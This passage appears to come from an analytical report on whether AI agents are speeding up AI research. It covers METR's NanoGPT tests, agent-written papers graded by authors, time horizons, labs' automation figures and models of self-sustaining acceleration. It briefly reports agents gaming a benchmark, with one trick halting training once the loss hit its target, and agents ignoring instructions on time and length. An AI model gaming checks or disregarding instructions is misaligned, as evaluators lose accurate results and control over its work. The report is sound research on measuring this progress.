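METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort, because it could not count the research behind borrowed ideas or the time contributors spent thinking and talking. If so, the true horizons are longer.

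The ranking of the models is also uncertain because each model was run only once. METR's error bands cover the noise in timing a given piece of code, but not chance differences in which ideas an agent tries, so a second run of GPT-5.5 might have beaten Opus 4.8.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50 per cent of the speedup from GPT-5.5. One rejected trick stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. The maintainer liked a few of the ideas, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models.

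In the human part of the study, a 1 per cent speedup unexpectedly required about the same amount of labour when training took three minutes as when it took one and a half. In the law of motion, a constant labour requirement means that β is close to zero, which would make the return to research, λ/β, very large. METR doubts that the requirement would stay constant over a wider range. The finding is a poor basis for estimating r because it covers a single doubling of speed and relies on rough guesses about hours.

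### Why two runs are not worth two researchers

If an agent can do $3,000 worth of work, a laboratory might hope to get $6,000 worth by running it twice. Cunningham and Shetty explain why this fails by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all the apples but picks slowly. An agent picks quickly but can reach only the low ones. If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then

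apples remaining = h · e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) · e^(−px)

where x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and p and q are the rates at which people and agents find apples per unit of spending. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose agents can reach 30 per cent of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people do (h = 0.3, p = 0.02, q = 0.2). The table shows how many apples agents and people would each pick alone.

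| Units spent | Agent alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 20 | 29% | 33% |
| 50 | 30% | 63% |

People overtake the agent at about 17 units, which is the agent's expenditure horizon in this example. The agent picks 26 per cent of the apples with the first ten units, but less than 4 per cent with the next ten, because few low apples remain. The best plan is to spend about 7 units on the agent and everything after that on people.

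In the standard growth model, better AI raises research effort and so raises the rate of progress. In the apple-picking model, an agent gives a one-time jump. People then continue from a better starting point at the same proportional rate as before, until a new AI model can find improvements that the last one couldn't. Cunningham and Shetty still expect total progress to look smooth, because companies release models often and people's discoveries open up new work for agents. Progress could also accelerate without human input if each doubling of agents' ability lets them find enough improvements to more than double the ability of the next generation. That depends on how many simple improvements nobody has found yet.

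The speedrun's history fits the picture of high and low apples. Muon, an optimiser that people invented during the contest, cut training time by 21 per cent, and developers have since used it to train models with a trillion parameters. Two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe each cut training time by about 1 per cent, one by replacing slow Python loops and the other by merging two operations on the chip. Agents can still combine many small gains. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let one try about 700 changes to a similar program over two days, and the 20 or so that worked made training about 11 per cent faster.

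The model came out in April 2026, and METR's results from three months later match it fairly well. This is only a mild success, because RE-Bench had already shown agents ahead at small budgets and people ahead at large ones, a pattern the model was partly meant to explain. The model also leaves out experimental compute and the help AI gives people. Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's contribution in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another. The two best results on NanoGPT correspond to only 15 to 22 hours, although agents had already found some of the easier improvements there.

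### Research questions without an automatic score

Much of a researcher's work has no score to improve. It involves deciding which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle a question and when to give up. Developers have tested agents on such work by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, and reviewers have accepted some of them. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones, and conference reviewing is unreliable. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

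Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call *shadow evaluations*. They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers and asked each paper's authors to grade the result. The agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differ from its training data.

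The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, GPUs for experiments and full access to the web. Each agent wrote a complete paper, and the authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the surrounding software, but none in the research code. Nearly all the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not fix.

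The agents' initial ideas were reasonable too, and both sets of authors recognised them as similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and after a weak negative result they dropped an idea and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on tables tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked to design offered no advantage. One grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

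Feedback from AI reviewers did not help the agents much, even though the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents typically responded by adding caveats or another small experiment, and neither started again with a new approach. Both also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

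Earlier studies had tested ideas and execution more separately. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025), natural language processing researchers reviewed ideas without knowing who had written them, and rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts but slightly less feasible. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), agents attempted four whole projects, and three failed during implementation or evaluation. The agents in the shadow evaluations had decent ideas and could run the experiments. They mostly failed in between, when deciding what a disappointing result meant and what to try next.

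Two papers are a very small sample. An agent with an even chance of writing an acceptable paper would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The test also required a paper at the end, so an agent could not simply report that it had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews so that others could check the grading.

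Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. The failures are therefore not specific to one model. The researchers could not properly test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, so it is still unknown whether stronger models would do better.

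A test at Anthropic suggests that models' research judgement is improving. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The test is useful for comparing models, but it does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the first set included only moments when researchers had chosen badly.

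### Why the time horizon became hard to measure

Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated METR's time horizon by timing skilled people on tasks from RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST and 66 new short tasks, and then giving the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

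Estimating a model's 50 per cent time horizon reliably requires tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose a model completes 70 per cent of four-hour tasks and 12 out of 20 sixteen-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer. Extending the curve to 50 per cent gives a horizon of 57 hours. If the model had completed 11 of the sixteen-hour tasks instead of 12, the estimate would fall by more than half, to 25 hours.

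METR ran into this problem in early 2026. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

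Longer tasks are expensive to include in a benchmark because people must first do them to measure how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update that added much longer tasks. METR had to estimate some of the times people need to complete them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

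The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results agree with the shadow evaluations and cover newer models, though they come from only a few kinds of task.

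A horizon of one week doesn't mean that an agent can do any week of a researcher's work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself acknowledges. A program can score every task in the original suite, none of the tasks involves other agents, and few punish mistakes or require careful use of scarce resources. The tasks do distinguish strong models from weak ones, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI could replace knowledge workers. But a model that gets better at tasks with clear answers may not improve as fast at other work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that between June and October 2026 the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

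### From test results to research effort

The growth model adds AI labour to research effort as if each copy of an agent were another researcher. The NanoGPT results are a good reason not to do this for current agents, since a thousand copies would mostly find the same improvements. It seems better to count an agent's work as a one-time saving for each problem and each new model. If a laboratory had 200 separate problems like NanoGPT and an agent saved 22 hours on each, the total would be 4,400 hours, or about two years of one person's work per model release. The number of problems is invented, and models have improved since July, but the calculation shows that a modest horizon adds little if running more copies doesn't multiply the saving.

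The saving would be larger on problems that people have neglected and on those where agents can check ideas quickly. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do better at finding good prompts and scaffolding than at improving pre-training, where it takes a long time to learn whether a change works at scale. A single figure for AI labour would not show this difference.

A modeller must also decide what share of the work agents can do. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and only rarely from sudden insights. It says that Claude does this kind of work well, and that setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be essential to faster progress, but say that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on it.

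If people still have to do 5 per cent of the work, research can go at most 20 times as fast, but if they have to do 40 per cent, it can go at most 2.5 times as fast. These limits come from the formula for partial speedups in the previous section and don't allow for any shortage of compute. Benchmarks cannot show which percentage is closer to the truth, because their designers have already chosen the problem and decided what counts as success.

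## What laboratories report and what the capability trend shows

AI laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much of their work AI does, but these figures don't show whether the work goes faster. The trend in model capabilities measures speed more directly, though it doesn't show what caused a change.

### Counting code

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines that the company's software can trace to Claude. It probably misses some of Claude's work, because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include code that no person typed. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, a figure that also counts scripts and experimental code.

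A rising share of AI-written code need not mean faster progress. Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines a day adds 400 lines of AI-written tests that nobody would have written before. AI now writes 80 per cent of the code, but the product is finished no sooner. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90 per cent of the pull requests, yet their preferred estimate of the gain in output was 1.46×.

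Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for the number of lines, which removes one reason to pad the code.

The two figures are only roughly consistent. If output rose to eight times its 2024 level and Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, engineers wrote the other 20 per cent, which is 1.6 times their whole output in 2024. Engineers probably don't type more code than before, so Claude's true share is likely to be closer to the leaders' figure of 90 per cent.

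Thomas Kwa of METR argues that an eightfold rise in code implies a much smaller gain in research speed, though some of his colleagues disagree. If engineers spent half their time on other work, and each project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double their output of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that they now use far more code for each project. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, research speeds up by a factor of 8^s, where s is the share of their time that engineers spend coding. That is 2.3× for a share of 40 per cent and 1.5× for 20 per cent, provided the extra lines are as useful as the old ones.

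Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a coding session without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges the sessions. The rate could also rise if staff learned which problems to give Claude, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can affect it over short periods.

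### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, AL0 to AL5. The table combines the definitions and August figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

| Level | What AI does | Share of work, August 2026 |
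|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From nothing up to limited help | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Everything from finding the problem to deploying the solution, with no person involved | None |

In February, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work. Anthropic bases the index on internal records such as Slack messages and documents, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Thinking and conversation leave fewer traces in these records than coding does, so the index may underweight work that people still lead.

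Any share of "work" depends on how the rater divides the work into tasks and weights them. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. With such a list, a company could report "writing experiment code" separately from "deciding what experiment to run next", instead of combining them in a single percentage.

The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent is large partly because "leads" is a threshold. If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a quarter of the work across it. The effect on speed may also be modest. If the tasks that Claude leads took no human time and everything else stayed the same, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Supervision reduces that gain and AI's help with the remaining tasks adds to it, but the index measures neither.

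The index could rise without any gain in speed. Suppose AI leads one of a laboratory's 100 units of work. The laboratory then has AI do 34 extra units that nobody needed. AI now leads 35 of 134 units, or 26 per cent, but the original work takes as long as before.

Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from the curve that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. But the curve covers only six months, and any share has to level off before it reaches 100 per cent. Work at AL4 also still needs a supervisor, so a laboratory where AI leads every task has not fully automated its research.

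### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has announced a milestone rather than a data series. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene.

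The length of interventions matters more than their number. Ten minutes of help on a six-hour task preserves nearly all of the time saved, but three hours of checking and repair removes half of it. The definition also leaves out choosing research questions, which OpenAI says people still do. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

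### Looking for a bend in the capability trend

Extra code that waits for review, or experiments that lead nowhere, will not make the next model better. An analyst can therefore ignore who does the work and check whether capabilities are rising faster than before. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, does this in *Import AI 458* (2026), using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure the pace of AI progress.

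In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Progress among released models therefore sped up in 2024 and has stayed fairly steady since.

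AI help is unlikely to have caused the 2024 speedup, because the speedup came before coding agents were widely used. The speedup also may not be real. *General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI abilities, points out that the ECI's modelling assumptions determine the size of one point. People also design benchmarks around what current models can and cannot do. The same distortion could therefore affect both the ECI and METR's time horizon, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence of a speedup than it seems.

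The steady pace since then is consistent with AI having contributed either a little or a lot. In the law of motion with λ and β both at 0.5, so that r = 1, research effort has to triple every year for algorithmic efficiency to keep tripling, because ideas get harder to find. If staff and experiments together provide that growth, AI's contribution does not have to increase. If they only double research effort each year, AI has to multiply it by a further 1.5 each year, or about 3.4-fold over three years.

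Figures for staff and experimental compute could show which case is true, but the public estimates for OpenAI end in 2025. An analyst would also have to subtract the effect of training compute from the capability trend. If compute growth slowed and the trend held, software progress must have sped up.

This ambiguity explains much of the disagreement between sceptics and laboratory leaders. Ramez Naam bases his scepticism on measured results, including the slow growth in the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models can complete. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Dario Amodei argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Both can be right, because research can go faster than it would without AI and still not produce the explosion people extrapolate. Naam's evidence counts against a large recent acceleration in the kinds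 of work it covers, but it cannot show how slow progress would have been without AI.

### What unreleased models add

Public scores also lag behind the research. A new algorithm has to wait for the next training run, and the finished model then goes through testing before release. Suppose progress doubles from 15 to 30 ECI points a year. After six months, the laboratory's best internal model is 7.5 points above the old trend. If release takes four months, outsiders see only the first two months of the change. That is a gain of 2.5 points over the old trend, which they could easily attribute to one unusually good model.

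METR avoided this delay at one company by examining internal data. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined data from August to October and interviewed about 15 employees. The data covered three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express. METR measured them with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

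Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to the newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz acknowledges that the scores of public models alone would fit a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos.

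The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×. The estimate was 1.4× when models from all developers were included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR judges the acceleration to be about twofold but would not be surprised by 1.3× or 3×.

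METR also lists reasons why the index could mislead. The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 per cent above the one METR used for comparison, the 1.9× figure falls to about 1.6×. However, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has at times understated the growth in models' real-world impact. On this evidence, it seems likely that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but by an uncertain amount, and the finding does not cover other laboratories.

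### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stresses how uncertain that figure is. Interviews with staff support a large role for AI. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

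METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, but according to the R&D Automation Index, Claude still led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's R&D in February 2026. AI-led work therefore cannot explain how the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which could have started earlier. METR thinks that causes other than AI also played a large role in late 2025. The effect of Claude's 26 per cent share in August would appear mostly in models that finish training later.

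Attribution matters because Anthropic treats a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI as a warning threshold. According to Brinsa, the company wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97× from one of the indicators in that version.

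In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5×, according to Mowshowitz. That lower bound is below the threshold, but Anthropic could still have reached it.

A twofold acceleration over the past might not meet the criterion, because people may have caused part of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without the additional AI help would be 1.18 times as fast as before. AI then multiplies the pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. With the same 80 per cent share, AI's multiplier would be about 1.2 if the total acceleration were 1.3×, and about 2.1 if it were 3×.

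These figures compare today with a period when AI already gave some help. If AI made research 1.2 times as fast in that earlier period, the full speedup from AI today would be about 1.9×, close to the threshold. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends partly on whether the comparison is with the past or with a laboratory without AI.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading of the later assessment, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. The calculations above make either answer defensible. A doubled pace would not by itself show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

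METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived. Anthropic removed the underlying analysis from the public version, so outsiders cannot compare it with the arguments about scarce experimental compute.

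### When companies measure themselves

Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate these figures. Signs of rapid progress can impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. But crossing a safety threshold invites regulation and could oblige the company to take costly precautions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration. This conclusion covers only one case and doesn't establish a motive.

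In May 2026, an external review by METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the research itself.

Outside review is useful only to the extent that others can see the evidence. METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version gives estimates and ranges for the size of the acceleration, but readers have to rely much more on METR's judgement about its cause.

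Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is plausible, but it also gives laboratories the most reason to withhold the most useful evidence about acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the wider problem that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

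## How the parts are joined into a forecast

The measurements in the earlier sections come in different units. Studies of software progress measure doublings of algorithmic efficiency, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability in points, and uplift studies measure hours or output. To forecast whether progress will accelerate, a modeller has to convert each unit into the next around a full feedback loop, in which better software makes a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and that effort improves the software again.

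### A condition with three factors

Cunningham and colleagues write the strength of this loop as a product of three numbers. With compute and human labour fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

r × e × c > 1

Here c is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, A, which measures how much more capable a model becomes when its software improves. The elasticity of research effort with respect to capability is e, which measures how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI becomes more capable. As in the earlier sections, r is the return to research.

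If A rises by 1 per cent, capability rises by c per cent, research effort by e × c per cent, and A by a further r × e × c per cent in the long run. If r × e × c is greater than 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last. The standard model assumes that research effort rises in proportion to A, so e × c equals 1 and the condition reduces to the familiar r > 1.

Capability has no natural unit, so Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the ECI score. On that scale, e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the number of points gained when A grows by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit of its natural logarithm). A different scale would change e and c but not their product.

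### The calibration

For r, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software improves threefold a year and that research effort also grows threefold, so r = 1. For c, they use 6.5, the slope of a regression of ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute. At that slope, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points and increasing it tenfold adds 15. They also assume that better software raises capability in the same way as more compute, which would be untrue if the gains from better algorithms depended on the scale of training.

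They found almost no evidence on e, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The loop sustains itself if 1 × e × 6.5 is above 1, so e must be above about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

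Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with the recent past. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. This makes the product of the three factors about 0.56, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it would have to be to sustain itself. They conclude that AI progress has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration, though they think e has been rising.

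### Testing the calibration

The following figures are calculated from the same formula and are not published estimates. The fourfold uplift is the least certain input. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4× to 2×, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point. The fourfold uplift gives 9 per cent if it applies to research as a whole. If it applies only to the speed of staff, and labour has a weight of one-third in research effort with experimental compute making up the rest, the result is 3 per cent.

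The rate of software progress matters just as much, because it determines r. The table keeps everything else as in the calibration.

| Software progress per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.63 | 24% |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| 6× | 1.63 | 9.4% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7.3% |

Anson Ho's best guess is that software improves 10× a year. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the fourfold uplift is enough and the conclusion reverses. The conclusion reverses once software improves about 7× a year, or nearly 50× a year if the uplift is only twofold.

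But changing the figure for software progress while leaving c at 6.5 may be inconsistent. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software improves threefold, a c of 6.5 implies a rise of about 16 ECI points a year, close to the actual trend of about 15. If software improves tenfold instead, the same c implies 24 points, far more than anyone has observed. To fit the trend, c would have to fall to about 4.1. The threshold would then be 12 per cent, and the fourfold uplift would again be too small.

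Research effort could also be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave out growth in AI labour because they do not know the spending shares and assume that AI's share is still small. If AI labour made up 5 per cent of research spending and grew 100-fold a year, total research effort would grow about 3.6-fold a year, r would fall to 0.86, and the threshold would rise to 18 per cent.

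The most serious weakness of the 9 per cent figure is that it averages over more than a year. Suppose uplift rose from 1× to 2× over the first 12 points and from 2× to 4× over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The calculation also takes its 16 points from Claude Opus 4.8 and its fourfold uplift from a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The figure is decent evidence that the loop was too weak on average after early 2025, but poor evidence of its current strength.

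### More copies and smarter copies

A laboratory can get more AI labour by running more copies of a model or by running a better model. To compare the two, Cunningham and colleagues measure effective AI labour as

K × C^γ

where K is the compute for running AI researchers, C is capability and γ is the value of a more capable model relative to more copies. If the laboratory spends its money efficiently, e equals γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI.

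The only estimates of γ come from 2023 work by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI on how much training compute a developer can save by using more compute when the model runs. Their work implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so one more ECI point is worth about as much as 16 to 35 per cent more copies. The range combines results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

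With these values, e reaches 0.15 only if running AI takes up between half and all of the research budget. If that share is 10 per cent, one ECI point adds between 1.5 and 3 per cent to research effort, which is similar to the estimate from METR's survey.

The same numbers can be used for a rough check of the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to A. A doubling of A adds about 4.5 ECI points. At a γ of 0.15, this makes each AI researcher about twice as useful, which matches the standard assumption. At a γ of 0.3, each becomes almost four times as useful, and the standard model understates the loop. But in the formula, enough copies of a weak model can still replace a strong one, which is Tadepalli's objection to the standard model.

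Reducing the compute needed to run a model creates a further loop, since a laboratory can then run more copies on the same chips. In principle, this loop could make progress accelerate even if the three-factor product is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is weak at present, because agents in METR's NanoGPT test gained little from spending beyond the low thousands of dollars.

### When some tasks still need people

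Tadepalli avoids a fixed exchange rate between quality and quantity by dividing research into tasks. In his model, *capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people delay the rest of the research, whereas improving only capability spreads the same compute over more tasks without increasing the AI workforce.

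How much the remaining human tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. The table uses his formula for the maximum increase in research effort that unlimited AI labour could produce, compared with people working alone.

| Share of tasks that only people can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 2.5× | 5.9× |
| 20% | 5× | 8.5× | 62× |
| 10% | 10× | 22× | 370× |
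| 5% | 20× | 54× | 2,200× |

Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. The middle column uses the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for human and AI effort in software development. These two values give ceilings that differ by a factor of 17 for the same 10 per cent of tasks, and neither value comes from research in an AI laboratory.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he infers capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that a model can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. He then uses the 96 tasks in METR's suite to estimate how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. He attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to software. At that rate, software progress alone would reduce the human share of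 tasks by about two-thirds each year.

He then calculates a separate return for each kind of progress. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1. The capability return is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and the efficiency return is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He also draws all the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times, and both returns are above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws.

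Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress end in an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

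The high capability return is less reliable than its distance from 1 suggests. METR chose its tasks because a program can score them, so their lengths may not match those of research tasks. Agents also fail at some short tasks that require judgement, which contradicts the assumption that length alone determines whether a model can do a task. If σ is 0 and long tasks are as common as the upper end of his range allows, the capability return falls to about 0.5.

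He calculates the efficiency return with staff as the only research input. If research effort grew as fast as Ho and Whitfill's combined measure of staff and compute at OpenAI, the return would be 0.80. So the 49 per cent applies if a shortage of experiments does not hold researchers back.

### Narrow research skill and broad capability

A single capability score cannot represent the case from the opening section, in which algorithms improve ever faster but broader abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the *narrow* capability that helps find better algorithms from the *broad* capability that raises economic output. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for software progress to accelerate.

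Suppose A starts doubling twice a year instead of once, but each doubling adds 4 points to a measure of broad capability instead of 10. Software progress is then twice as fast, but broad capability rises by 8 points a year, down from 10. This could happen if larger training runs are enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms but not at other work.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The narrow kind would probably still reach well beyond AI research, because mathematics and much of programming also have answers that a computer can check. It might also turn into a broad acceleration, because a system that searches for ways to raise benchmark scores could find an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce.

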